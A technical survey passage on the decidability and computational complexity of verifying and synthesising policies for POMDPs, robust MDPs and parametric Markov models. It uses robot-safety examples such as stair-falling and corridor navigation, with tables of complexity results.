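No general algorithm can decide whether the optimal value of a discounted POMDP is above 0. Consider an agent that observes nothing, feeds letters to a probabilistic automaton, and can stop at any time. Stopping gives a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and −1 otherwise, and all other rewards are 0. If the automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability p, stopping after that word gives an expected discounted reward of γ^n · (2p − 1), where γ is the discount factor. The optimal value is therefore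 above 0 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, which is undecidable in general.

Approximating the value of the same POMDP is easy because discounting makes the reward for long words almost zero. In the two-counter construction, a halting computation of ten steps needs a word with about 8 × 10^60 copies of the computation. At a discount factor of 0.95, the reward for that word is below 10^(−10^59). An algorithm that outputs 0 is correct to within 0.01 whether or not the machine halts.

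For any threshold λ, a verifier can compute the truncated value and its error bound for increasing N. If the true value differs from λ, the resulting interval eventually excludes λ, so the verifier can tell whether the value is above or below it. The procedure runs forever only if the value equals λ. It therefore confirms every "yes" to the strict question of whether the value is above λ, and every "no" to the non-strict question of whether it is at least λ.

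The automaton example doesn't settle the non-strict question, because an agent can earn 0 by never stopping, so the value is always at least 0. In October 2026, Latha and colleagues listed the non-strict problem for expected discounted reward as open. They credited the undecidability of the strict problem to the 2003 paper by Madani, Hanks and Condon.

Brice and colleagues describe the 2003 paper more broadly, as showing undecidability for the infinite horizon "with undiscounted and discounted payoff". That description is accurate for the strict threshold and for exact computation in any form that allows comparison with λ. It shouldn't be taken to cover the non-strict threshold or approximation, which the paper rules out only for undiscounted objectives.

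*Uniform Value and Decidability* (2024) considers a class of undiscounted models, called ergodic, in which the agent observes nothing and the long-run value doesn't depend on the initial belief. Here too, an algorithm can approximate the value, but none can compute it exactly.

### Approximating the probability of staying safe

Unlike the reachability value, the safety value can be approximated in every POMDP. Maximising the probability of staying safe means minimising the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Condon and Lipton's argument covers models in which the run ends with probability 1 under every policy, in either the bad state or a safe one. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues prove the result for all POMDPs in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, a chapter published in August 2025.

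The difficulty is that an agent may be safe without ever becoming certain of it. In one example, the agent sees the same signal at every step, and after n signals the probability that it has escaped the danger is (3^n − 1)/(3^n + 1), which gives 1/2, 4/5, 13/14 and so on. The tree of beliefs is infinite, and every belief in it assigns a positive probability to danger.

For a chosen error ε, Bertrand and colleagues proceed as follows:

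1. They compute all belief supports from which some policy avoids the bad state with certainty. There are finitely many supports, so this step always ends.
2. They treat a belief as safe if one of these supports has probability at least 1 − ε in it. This changes the value by at most ε. In the example with ε = 1/8, the belief counts as safe after the third signal, and the infinite tree becomes a finite model.
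3. They explore the remaining beliefs to greater and greater depth, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the bad state.

The two bounds meet because, from every remaining belief, every policy has at least a fixed probability β > 0 of reaching the bad state within a fixed number of steps. A run therefore eventually ends in either the bad state or a belief that counts as safe.

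For n states and a smallest transition probability ν, the guaranteed β is (1 − ε) · min(ν, ε/n)^(2^(n+1)). With ten states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10^(−6144), so the proof shows that the algorithm stops but gives no useful limit on its running time.

The argument fails for reachability because an agent trying to reach the target may benefit from waiting. In the two-counter POMDPs, the agent gains by reading ever longer words before the automaton accepts or rejects, so no fixed number of steps is enough to decide the outcome of a fixed fraction of runs.

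It is undecidable whether some policy stays safe forever with probability above λ, but, as with discounted rewards, a search can confirm every "yes". Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that if some policy stays safe with probability above λ, a finite-state controller does too. A run that stays safe forever must, with probability 1, reach a belief from which the agent can guarantee safety. If a policy safely reaches such a belief with probability above λ, it also does so within some fixed number of steps with probability above λ. The controller then has to remember only those steps and a finite-memory policy for the time after them.

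| Objective in a general POMDP | Computing the value | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over N steps, N at most the number of states | Exactly | PSPACE-complete |
| Discounted reward | To any precision | Strict form undecidable, non-strict form open |
| Safety without a time limit | To any precision | Undecidable, but "is the value 1?" is EXPTIME-complete |
| Reachability without a time limit | No guaranteed error below 1/2 | Undecidable, including "is the value 1?" |

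Chatterjee and colleagues show that it is decidable whether the value of a safety objective is 1, because there is always a policy that attains the highest probability of staying safe. Limit-sure and almost-sure safety are therefore equivalent.

### Discounted accident costs

Many POMDP solvers offer their guarantees only for discounted reward, so a certifier may be tempted to charge a cost of 1 for an accident and bound the expected discounted cost. This is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an accident ends the run and the discounted cost is at most c. An accident within the first T steps counts for at least γ^(T−1), so

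probability of an accident within T steps ≤ c / γ^(T−1).

At a discount factor of 0.95, an accident at step 100 adds only 0.95^99 ≈ 0.006 to the discounted cost. A discounted cost of 0.001 therefore guarantees only that the probability of an accident within 100 steps is at most about 0.16. For horizons of 136 steps or more, it guarantees nothing about this probability, because a policy that is certain to have an accident at step 136 can have a discounted cost just below 0.001.

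| | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident within 10 steps, at cost 0.001 | at most 0.0016 | at most 0.0010 |
| Accident within 100 steps | at most 0.16 | at most 0.0011 |
| Accident within 1,000 steps | no bound | at most 0.0027 |
| Steps to compute the cost to within 0.0001 | 180 | 9,206 |

(The last row uses the smaller truncation error γ^N, since the agent pays for an accident at most once.)

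Discounting also distorts the choice of policy. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that earns an extra 0.01 on its first step and then falls for certain at step 100 scores higher than one that never falls. The distortion is harmless when the goal is to reach a state, because discounting can only reduce the reward for reaching it. If the expected discounted reward for reaching the charger is 0.9, the probability of reaching it is at least 0.9.

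A discount factor closer to 1 tightens the accident bound, but no algorithm can compute, for every POMDP, a factor high enough to bring the best discounted reward for reaching a target within 0.01 of the undiscounted probability. Such an algorithm could be used to approximate the reachability value, which is undecidable. If the robot has to be safe for a known time, the certifier can drop the discount and directly bound the probability of an accident within that many steps. A horizon of 10,000 steps requires about the same look-ahead as a discount factor of 0.999, and the result is the probability used in the requirement.

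## Checking one given policy and deciding whether a safe policy exists

Suppose a delivery robot must have a probability of at most 0.01 of ever falling down the stairs. A verifier can examine this requirement in three ways:

- Does this policy meet it?
- Does some policy meet it?
- Do all policies meet it?

If this policy meets the requirement, that result covers only one trained agent. If no policy meets it, more training won't help unless someone changes the robot or the building. If all policies meet it, so does every agent trained for this model.

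Asking whether all policies satisfy a bound is equivalent to asking whether some policy violates it. The direction of the bound matters in a POMDP because an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable risk of a fall but not the highest. The table gives the complexity for a model whose states are all listed, and assumes that the policy being checked is a finite-state controller.

| Model and requirement | This policy | Some policy | All policies |
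|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, probability of reaching a state | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| MDP, a whole PCTL formula | Polynomial | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| POMDP, reward over N steps, N at most the number of states | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP, reaching a state with probability 1 | Polynomial | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| POMDP, reaching a state with probability above 1/2 | Polynomial | Undecidable | Undecidable |

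### Solving the chain of a fixed controller

Checking one finite-state controller is easy because the verifier only has to analyse the Markov chain it induces. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, a paper first presented in 1999, give the probability of moving from memory node q and hidden state s to node q′ and state s′ as

Σ_a ψ(q, a) · T(s′ | s, a) · Σ_o O(o | s′) · η(q, o, q′),

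where ψ(q, a) is the probability that the controller picks action a in node q, and η(q, o, q′) is the probability that it moves to node q′ after observation o. With n states and m memory nodes, the chain has n · m states, and the verifier solves one linear equation for each. It never computes a belief.

Three policies for the corridor without noise show what the equations look like:

- **Always move east.** From the left cell, the agent reaches the goal in one step. From the right cell, the equation is x = x, which any number satisfies. A search of the graph shows that the goal is out of reach from there, so x = 0 and the policy succeeds with probability 1/2.
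- **Flip a fair coin at every step.** From either cell, x = 1/2 + x/2, so the agent succeeds with probability 1. The expected number of steps satisfies t = 1 + t/2, which gives 2.
- **Alternate between east and west.** This takes one bit of memory. The agent needs one step from the left cell and two from the right cell, so 1.5 on average.

With the noisy motors, which send the robot the opposite way with probability 0.1, the alternating controller needs four equations for the expected number of steps:

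t(left, 1) = 1 + 0.1 · t(left, 2), t(left, 2) = 1 + 0.9 · t(left, 1),

t(right, 1) = 1 + 0.9 · t(right, 2), t(right, 2) = 1 + 0.1 · t(right, 1).

The expected number of steps is about 1.21 from the left cell and 2.09 from the right, an average of 1.65. The coin-flipping policy still takes 2.

Larger cases remain manageable. A 1,000-state POMDP with a 50-node controller gives 50,000 equations. Meuleau and colleagues solve such systems by repeated sweeps that update every unknown from the current estimates. They estimate that each sweep takes about m² · K · n operations, where m is the number of controller nodes, n is the number of states, and K is the average number of successors of a state. With K = 5, a sweep takes about 12.5 million operations.

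### Searching for a controller of a fixed size

If the trained policy fails the check, another controller of the same size may still pass. There are finitely many deterministic controllers of a given size, because each node has one action, and one successor node for each observation. With two actions and two observations, there are 64 controllers with two nodes, 312.5 million with five and about 10²³ with ten. A passing controller is a short certificate that anyone can check by solving its equations, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. Meuleau and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard.

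They also give a way to avoid trying every controller. Their program fixes the controller's choices one at a time. After each choice, it computes an upper bound on the achievable value by letting the remaining choices depend on the hidden state, which turns the problem into a fully observed MDP on the pairs. If the bound is below the value of a controller already found, the program skips every controller that shares the choices fixed so far. This still takes exponential time in the worst case.

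Randomised controllers can do much better than deterministic ones of the same size, as the coin-flipping policy does in the corridor, but there are infinitely many of them. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that finding the best one is NP-hard even for "blind" controllers, which draw every action from one fixed distribution. The proof reduces from the independent set problem, which is to decide whether a graph has j vertices with no edges between them. In the MDP it constructs, every vertex is both a state and an action, and choosing a vertex moves the agent there. The agent is penalised whenever it chooses its current vertex or a neighbour of it. If j vertices have no edges between them, the agent can choose each with probability 1/j, and it is then penalised only when it repeats a vertex, which happens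 with probability 1/j. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, no distribution does better than 1/j when j is the size of the largest such set, so the lowest achievable probability of a penalty determines that size.

The other reduction by Vlassis and colleagues shows why the problem may not be in NP. The agent starts in one of several rooms and doesn't know which. Room i costs c_i per step, and only action i leads out of it. A good controller gives more probability to the exits of rooms with higher costs, and the best probabilities depend on the square roots of the costs. With two rooms that cost 2 and 3 and a discount factor of 8/9, the best probability for the first exit is irrational, about 0.437. Deciding whether some controller meets a cost target then amounts to comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP. Vlassis and colleagues note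 that researchers conjecture this comparison problem to be in P, but that its complexity had been unresolved for at least 35 years.

The blind-controller problem is in PSPACE because it is a question about polynomial inequalities. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) shows that searching for a randomised controller of fixed size is equivalent to choosing the unknown probabilities in a Markov chain. For reachability, this is ETR-complete when the bound is non-strict, but the paper proves only NP-hardness for strict bounds. The two cases differ in that a polynomial may reach a bound only at a single irrational point, whereas if it exceeds the bound anywhere, it does so at infinitely many rational points. When the number of unknowns is fixed, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. A search for two-node controllers,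 which has six unknowns in the corridor, therefore scales well with the size of the environment.

The search is simpler when the controller may use different rules at each step of a finite horizon, the case studied in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026). A run then uses each random choice at most once, so the expected reward is linear in the probabilities of each choice when the others are held fixed. Replacing a random choice with its best single action therefore never lowers the reward, so some deterministic controller is optimal, and the problem is NP-complete. This argument fails if the agent reuses the same random choice at every step, because the expected reward can then be nonlinear in its probabilities.

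Bovy and colleagues also compare environments over a finite horizon with unrestricted policies. The problem is NP-complete both for an agent that sees nothing and for one that sees either the exact state or nothing at each step. It stays PSPACE-complete for POMDPs that sometimes reveal the state and give partial information in between, even though revealing the state makes several infinite-horizon problems decidable.

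A bound on memory also makes limit-sure reachability decidable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, illustrate the problem with an agent that sees nothing and can wait or commit. Waiting eventually moves it from a bad position to a good one, and it fails if it commits before then. If each wait makes the move with probability 1/2, an agent that commits with probability ε at every step succeeds with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 0.98 for ε = 0.01 and 0.998 for ε = 0.001. At ε = 0 it waits forever and never succeeds, so the value is 1 but no single policy attains it.

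Their algorithm instead guesses a rank for each action. An action of rank k has probability proportional to ε^k, so waiting gets rank 0 and committing gets rank 1. The ranks are a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The undecidability proof for limit-sure reachability doesn't apply here, because it needs policies that repeat longer and longer words, and such policies need more and more memory.

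| Controller of fixed size | Requirement | Complexity of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Discounted cost at most r | NP-complete |
| Randomised | Reaching the target with probability at least λ | ETR-complete |
| Randomised | Reaching the target with probability above λ | NP-hard, in ETR |
| Randomised | Almost-sure or limit-sure reachability | NP-complete |
| With a clock | Reward over N steps | NP-complete |

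A negative answer from any of these searches rules out only controllers up to the chosen size. In the corridor, for example, every memoryless policy needs at least 2 steps on average, but a policy with one bit of memory needs only 1.5.

### One policy for a whole PCTL formula

PCTL model checking tests each probability bound against the worst policy for that bound, whereas a designer needs one policy that meets all the bounds at once. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston et al., 2022) stresses that the two problems differ and calls the second one synthesis.

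Take the robot that can dash or creep past the stairwell. The designer wants it to reach the charger with probability at least 0.93, and to get there in the very first step with probability at least 0.5:

P≥0.93 [F charger] and P≥0.5 [X charger].

A robot that always creeps has probability 0.95 overall but only 0.38 for the first step. A robot that dashes first has 0.9 for both. No deterministic policy meets both bounds, but dashing with probability 0.3 in the first step and creeping from then on does, with 0.935 overall and 0.536 for the first step. The robot also has to remember whether it has taken its first step. If it dashed with the same probability at every step, that probability would have to be at least 0.23 to meet the first-step bound, and its overall probability would then be at most 0.929, which is too low.

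Brázdil, Brožek, Forejt and Kučera proved in 2006 that no algorithm can decide whether a suitable policy exists when policies may use unlimited memory. Here the agent sees the state at every step, so the undecidability doesn't come from hidden information. Bordais and colleagues report that it holds for both deterministic and randomised policies. The problem is decidable for memoryless policies. It is NP-complete if they are deterministic. If they are randomised, it is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, and the proven upper bound is exponential time. A PSPACE bound also appears in the literature, but Bordais and colleagues found no convincing argument for it.

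Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, describe the undecidability result in two ways. They call PCTL synthesis undecidable for policies with memory in their introduction, but mark the same case as unknown in their summary table because the known proofs concern slightly richer logics. Bordais and colleagues state the result for PCTL itself, and the table above follows them. Neither paper rules out decidable fragments. Ohlmann and colleagues list as open the decidability of the whole safe fragment, whose formulas a finite run can violate but never confirm.

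They give an algorithm for part of that fragment, including nested requirements such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot always remains in situations from which it avoids the stairs forever with probability at least 0.99". The algorithm is complete if some policy would still satisfy the formula with every bound slightly tightened. Bordais and colleagues give a doubly exponential algorithm for deterministic policies and requirements that look a fixed number of steps ahead from every point of a run, such as "at every moment, the probability of reaching a good state within five steps is at least 0.95".

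Checking the whole formula on the Markov chain induced by a given policy takes polynomial time. Undecidability matters when a team's training keeps failing and they want to know whether any policy can satisfy the formula.

### Where a fixed policy helps less

The bound for checking a given policy is polynomial in n · m, the number of pairs, and either factor can be extremely large.

When an environment has a compact description, the number of states n can be exponential in the length of that description. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* proves that comparing an average reward with a threshold is then PSPACE-hard even when the model has only one action, so that there is nothing to choose. That action can simulate any computation that uses polynomial memory, and the reward stops if the computation rejects. The known method for evaluating a policy writes out all the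 states and takes exponential time. Finding the best policy for a fully observed compact MDP is EXPTIME-complete, so fixing the policy simplifies the problem far less than it does when the states are listed. For compact POMDPs, finding a memoryless policy is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems with exponentially long certificates. Mundhenk and colleagues had earlier found closely related finite-horizon problems complete for EXPTIME and NEXPTIME.

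A short horizon helps somewhat. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that, for a compact MDP, a compact policy and a horizon written in unary, deciding whether the expected reward exceeds a given number is complete for PP. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all random outcomes are successes, and it includes NP. The hard part is distinguishing a probability of 0.5 from one barely above it. A certifier who accepts statistical evidence can simulate the policy instead. About 18,500 independent runs estimate a success probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however many states the model has, but that is too coarse to confirm a fall probability of one in a million.

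If the policy is a neural network, the verifier has to run it once for every reachable state to build the induced chain. At one millisecond per run, this would take about 12 days for a model with 30 binary features if all their combinations are reachable. If the network has internal memory, the number of memory values m can also be very large. A recurrent network that carries 64 numbers of 32 bits from step to step is a finite-state controller with up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ (about 10⁶¹⁶) memory nodes. The verifier needs only the reachable ones, but their number may not be known in advance. One workaround is to extract a small controller from the network and verify that instead.

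If a policy keeps learning, its weights change with experience, so they are part of its memory. A verifier can freeze the weights and check the resulting policy, but the guarantee no longer applies after the next update. A bound on all policies suits such an agent better. The linear program for a fully observed MDP covers policies with any memory, so its upper bound on the risk of a fall also holds for an agent that keeps learning, provided the MDP model is correct.

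Checking a policy with unlimited memory is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable with a time limit, because a program that has to choose an action at each of N steps can encounter only finitely many histories. However, the induced chain may need a separate state for every history, and with two possible observations per step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible histories of 100 steps.

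## Complexity results for uncertain transition probabilities

Most of the results so far assume that the verifier knows every transition probability exactly, but engineers estimate them from tests. If a robot's motor fails 45 times in 3,000 test steps, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.011 to 0.019. Such errors add up over a run. If the failure rate per step is between 0.01 and 0.02, the probability of a failure within 50 steps is between 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39 and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

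When transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range, a verifier can seek a guarantee that holds for the whole range. A robust MDP replaces the single distribution for each state and action with an uncertainty set of possible distributions, and a policy's value is its worst case over these sets. Researchers describe this worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent called nature. The difficulty of the computation depends on the shape of the sets, and even more on whether the unknown probabilities in different parts of the model are linked.

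### Intervals

In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. Suppose the robot beside the stairwell has these bounds:

| Action | Charger | Stairs | Still at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0 |
| Creep | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.65 |

The robust version of the value-iteration step is

x_s = max over a of [ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · x_s′ ],

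where U(s, a) is the uncertainty set. For intervals, a greedy rule finds the minimum. Give every next state its lower bound, then hand out the remaining probability in order of increasing value, filling each state up to its upper bound. For creeping, the lower bounds add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19. The stairs have the lowest value and take 0.04, the start takes 0.15, and the charger stays at 0.30. Creeping until the run leaves the start therefore succeeds with probability 0.30/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.857 in the worst case, while dashing succeeds with probability 0.87. With the exact probabilities used earlier, creeping was the better policy (0.95 against 0.9).

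At least one corner of the uncertainty set is always a worst case, but the greedy rule avoids listing the corners. If an action has 20 next states, each with probability between 0.04 and 0.06, the set has 184,756 corners, and the rule sorts only 20 numbers.

A certifier often wants a bound that holds for every policy and every admissible probability. Here the policy and nature pull in the same direction, so a linear program suffices. To bound the probability of a fall, it needs x_s ≥ Σ_i p_i · x_i for every action and every p within the bounds l_i ≤ p_i ≤ h_i, which is an infinite family of inequalities. One extra unknown μ per state and action, and one extra unknown y_i per next state, replace the family with

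x_s ≥ μ + Σ_i y_i, y_i ≥ h_i · (x_i − μ), y_i ≥ l_i · (x_i − μ).

These inequalities are enough because the p_i add up to 1, so Σ_i p_i · x_i = μ + Σ_i p_i · (x_i − μ), and each term of the last sum is at most y_i. By linear programming duality, some μ makes the bound exact. In the example, the smallest solution has x_start = 1/7, so every policy's probability of falling is at most 1/7 (about 0.143) for any true probabilities within the intervals.

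In 2013, Puggelli, Li, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia used duality in this way to check PCTL formulas on MDPs with convex uncertainty sets. Their algorithm still handles one subformula at a time and takes polynomial time for a large class of such sets. For interval MDPs, it lowered the upper bound from coNP to P.

Checking a given memoryless policy against the worst case also takes polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves this for discounted reward when the uncertainty sets are polytopes (bounded sets described by linear inequalities) and nature chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

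Finding a policy that works for every admissible probability is harder, because nature now chooses the probabilities against the agent. The linear program would need x_s ≥ Σ_i p_i · x_i only for nature's best choice of p, so p becomes an unknown that multiplies the unknowns x_i. For discounted reward, the problem is still in NP, since a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal and can serve as the certificate. But Suilen and Pérez show that a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, which are two-player games on graphs that are not known to be in P. This obstacle appears only when the discount factor is part of the input.

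### Rectangularity

These algorithms assume rectangularity, meaning that the unknown transition probabilities in different parts of the model vary independently. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if the distribution for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others. It is s-rectangular if the distributions for different states vary independently but those for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

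Suppose a robot must leave by a north or south door, and exactly one of the north and south floors is wet. If the north floor is dry, the north door is safe with probability 0.9 and the south door with probability 0.3. If the south floor is dry, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Under an (s, a)-rectangular model, both doors can have their worst-case probabilities at once, so the best guarantee is 0.3, from the south door. Under an s-rectangular model, both probabilities must correspond to the same wet floor, so a robot that goes north with probability 5/12 is safe with probability 0.55 whichever floor is wet.

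The (s, a)-rectangular bound is sound but pessimistic, since it covers a case that cannot occur. The tighter model takes more computation to solve. Suilen and Pérez place its threshold problem for discounted reward in PSPACE, using a formula of the form "there are policy probabilities such that for all transition probabilities ...". Optimal policies may have to randomise, as in the example. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) shows that the best value and the only optimal policy can both be irrational even when every number in the input is rational, so a linear program with rational coefficients cannot produce them directly.

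Without any rectangularity, nature's choice in one state can constrain its choice in another. Even checking a fixed policy against a reachability objective is then coNP-hard, as the results on parametric models below imply.

### Strongly polynomial algorithms in 2026

Ye proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for ordinary MDPs at a fixed discount factor, but no one proved a counterpart for common robust MDPs until 2026. A 2021 paper by Behzadian and colleagues claimed a polynomial bound for L∞ sets, in which each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a given radius. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* that this claim was an oversight. The claim relied on translating the robust MDP into a game with one move for every corner of an uncertainty set, and there can be exponentially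 many corners. They prove a strongly polynomial bound by a different method.

Robust policy iteration is policy iteration that judges each policy by its worst-case value. In Zhong and Ye's analysis, every T updates permanently rule out at least one more action, where T is the smallest whole number with γ^T < (1 − γ)/2. T is 72 for a discount factor of 0.95 and about 7,600 for 0.999. An MDP with 100 states and four actions per state has at most 300 actions to rule out, so at a discount factor of 0.95 the method stops after at most 21,600 updates.

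Each update also requires the worst-case value of a fixed policy, and nature chooses among infinitely many distributions. For intervals and L1 balls (sets in which the probabilities may differ from the estimates by a limited total amount), nature's best choice depends only on how the next states rank by value, so estimated values lead to a wrong choice only if they misrank some states. Zhong and Ye measure the error by the largest difference in true value between two misranked states, and show that this difference falls by more than half every T rounds.

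A halving argument alone would bound the number of rounds by the number of digits in the input, which is not enough for a strongly polynomial algorithm. But the measured error is always a difference between two entries of one fixed list of values. With 100 states there are 4,950 such differences, and Zhong and Ye prove that they fall into at most 197 ranges between successive powers of 2. The error can therefore move to a lower range at most 196 times before it reaches zero. The L∞ paper needed a related counting theorem, and it reports that Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, independently found a stronger version shortly after the paper's own proof.

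The table below gives results for (s, a)-rectangular sets and a fixed discount factor, with S states and A state-action pairs. Wasserstein balls limit how much probability may move and how far, so moving it to a nearby state uses less of the allowance than moving it to a distant one.

| Uncertainty set | Complexity of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| Intervals (including L∞ balls), L1 balls | Strongly polynomial, of order A · (S⁴ + A · S) operations |
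| Weighted L1 balls, Wasserstein balls | Strongly polynomial, of order A · (S⁷ + A · S · log S) operations |
| Any other polytope | Polynomial |
| Lp balls for p = 2, 3, 4, … | At least as hard as comparing sums of p-th roots with a whole number |

The first two rows combine the L∞ result, later work on L1 balls by Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets*, and the sharper, more general bounds of Zhong and Ye. The result in the third row is unlikely to improve soon, because Zhong and Ye show that a strongly polynomial algorithm for all polytopes, even one restricted to models with one state and one action, would give a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming. Whether such an algorithm exists is a famous open problem.

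They also construct a single linear program whose solutions are exactly the optimal value and all optimal policies. Its constraints encode a long enough run of robust policy iteration. The program's size grows with T, so it is polynomial for a fixed discount factor but can be exponential in the number of digits of the discount factor.

In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, robust policy iteration always needed several orders of magnitude fewer iterations than the theoretical bound allows. They ran it with exact fractions on models of up to 256 states, with L1 and L∞ uncertainty sets. The number of iterations stayed in the low double digits on four standard benchmarks (a grid world, inventory management, machine replacement and random MDPs). On a chain designed to be slow, it grew in proportion to the number of states. These models are small, and the experiments do not show how long exact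 arithmetic would take on a large one.

### Why round uncertainty sets are harder

An L2 ball contains the distributions within a given straight-line distance of the estimate. Suppose dashing is estimated to reach the charger with probability 0.9 and the stairs with probability 0.1, and the ball has radius 0.1. Moving probability t from the charger to the stairs gives a distribution at distance √(t² + t²) = t√2 from the estimate, so t is at most 0.1/√2. The worst-case success probability is therefore the irrational number 0.9 − 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.829.

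If the robot starts in one of many rooms at random, each with its own such action, its overall success probability involves a sum of many square roots, and comparing this probability with a threshold can require comparing that sum with a whole number. Asadi and colleagues use this idea, with sums of p-th roots, to prove hardness for Lp sets for every whole number p above 1. The proof applies even when the agent has no choices, so fixing the policy does not remove the hardness. They also show that the threshold problem for a fixed policy is in ETR, because polynomial equations and inequalities can describe nature's best choice.

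This hardness concerns comparing the worst-case value exactly with the threshold. Value iteration can still approximate the discounted worst case to any precision, so a certifier has trouble only if the value is extremely close to the threshold. A certifier can also enclose the ball in a box of intervals, which gives a sound lower bound of 0.8 in the example instead of 0.829.

### One unknown in many transitions

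A single physical quantity, such as the grip of a tyre, often affects many transitions. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability x of landing heads, between 0.4 and 0.6, and something bad happens if two tosses give heads and then tails. The probability of this is x(1 − x), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. An interval model lets the probability of heads differ between the tosses, so it gives a wider range, from 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 to 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36. In their 2020 paper on parametric MDPs, Junges and colleagues object that interval models even allow a coin's bias to depend on what the agent remembers.

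A parametric MDP avoids this by writing transition probabilities as polynomials in named unknowns, such as x and 1 − x. Their two-parameter example is a variant of Knuth and Yao's method for simulating a die with coin tosses, in which two coins take turns. Let x be the probability of heads for coin 1 and y for coin 2. In one layout that fits their numbers, the process produces a "two" as follows:

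1. Coin 1 must land heads.
2. If coin 2 then lands tails, coin 1 decides between "two" (tails) and "three" (heads).
3. If coin 2 lands heads instead, coin 1 decides between "one" (tails) and a return to the toss of coin 2 (heads).

Let q be the probability of a "two" after the first heads. Then q = (1 − y)(1 − x) + xy · q, and multiplying its solution by x gives

P("two") = x(1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

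The probability is 1/6 with fair coins, but only 0.1 with x = 0.4 and y = 0.7. If coin 1 is fair, the probability is above 0.15 when y is below 4/7, about 0.571.

If both unknowns lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives values from about 0.126 (at x = 0.4, y = 0.6) to about 0.191. An interval model that lets coin 1 change its bias between tosses gives a range from 0.084 to 0.284. This wider range would wrongly suggest that the die might violate a requirement that "two" come up with probability at least 0.1.

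For any parametric Markov chain, the probability of reaching a target is a quotient of two polynomials, as long as no transition probability drops to 0. According to Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, the number of terms is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of unknown parameters. Deciding whether some parameter values take the probability past a threshold is the same problem as searching for a randomised controller of fixed size. Both take polynomial time when the number of parameters is fixed. If an agent also has choices, the problem with a fixed number of parameters is in NP.

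Very simple chains suffice to prove ETR-completeness for arbitrarily many unknowns and non-strict thresholds, because coin tosses can encode polynomials. The probabilities of two successive tosses multiply, and a random choice between branches gives a weighted average of their probabilities. A negative term such as −xy equals (1 − x) + x(1 − y) − 1, where the first two terms are probabilities and the −1 moves into the threshold. Chains can therefore encode the question of whether a polynomial in many unknowns has a root.

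A certifier usually asks instead whether the probability of a fall is at most 0.01 for all values of the unknowns. Winkler and colleagues show that deciding whether some values make the probability exceed such a bound is NP-hard, so deciding whether the bound holds for all values is coNP-hard, even for a fixed policy. The simple chains in their proof use only x and 1 − x as unknown probabilities, so linear equations describe the uncertainty set. The problem is hard because different states share the same unknowns.

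Shared unknown probabilities matter for trained policies with memory. Fixing a memoryless policy in an interval MDP leaves at most one uncertain distribution for each state and action, and these distributions remain independent. A finite-state controller with 50 memory nodes can make 50 copies of each state, all with the same unknown probabilities. The verifier can check the controller in polynomial time if it treats the copies as independent, but the bound may be pessimistic. To get the exact range, it has to tie the copies together and solve a parametric chain with one or more unknowns for each uncertain action.

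### One of several known models

A multi-environment MDP represents uncertainty about which of a few known models is correct. It is a list of MDPs, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. For a warehouse robot, each environment might correspond to one of three possible motor types. The agent sees its state but not which environment it is in. The environment never changes, and a single policy has to perform well in every environment.

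In this setting the agent can learn which environment it is in. The Tiger problem, for example, has two environments, one for each door that may hide the tiger, and its value is 1 because the agent can keep listening. An s-rectangular model of the same uncertainty would have value 1/2, because nature could choose the tiger's position anew in every state, so the hints would give the agent no information.

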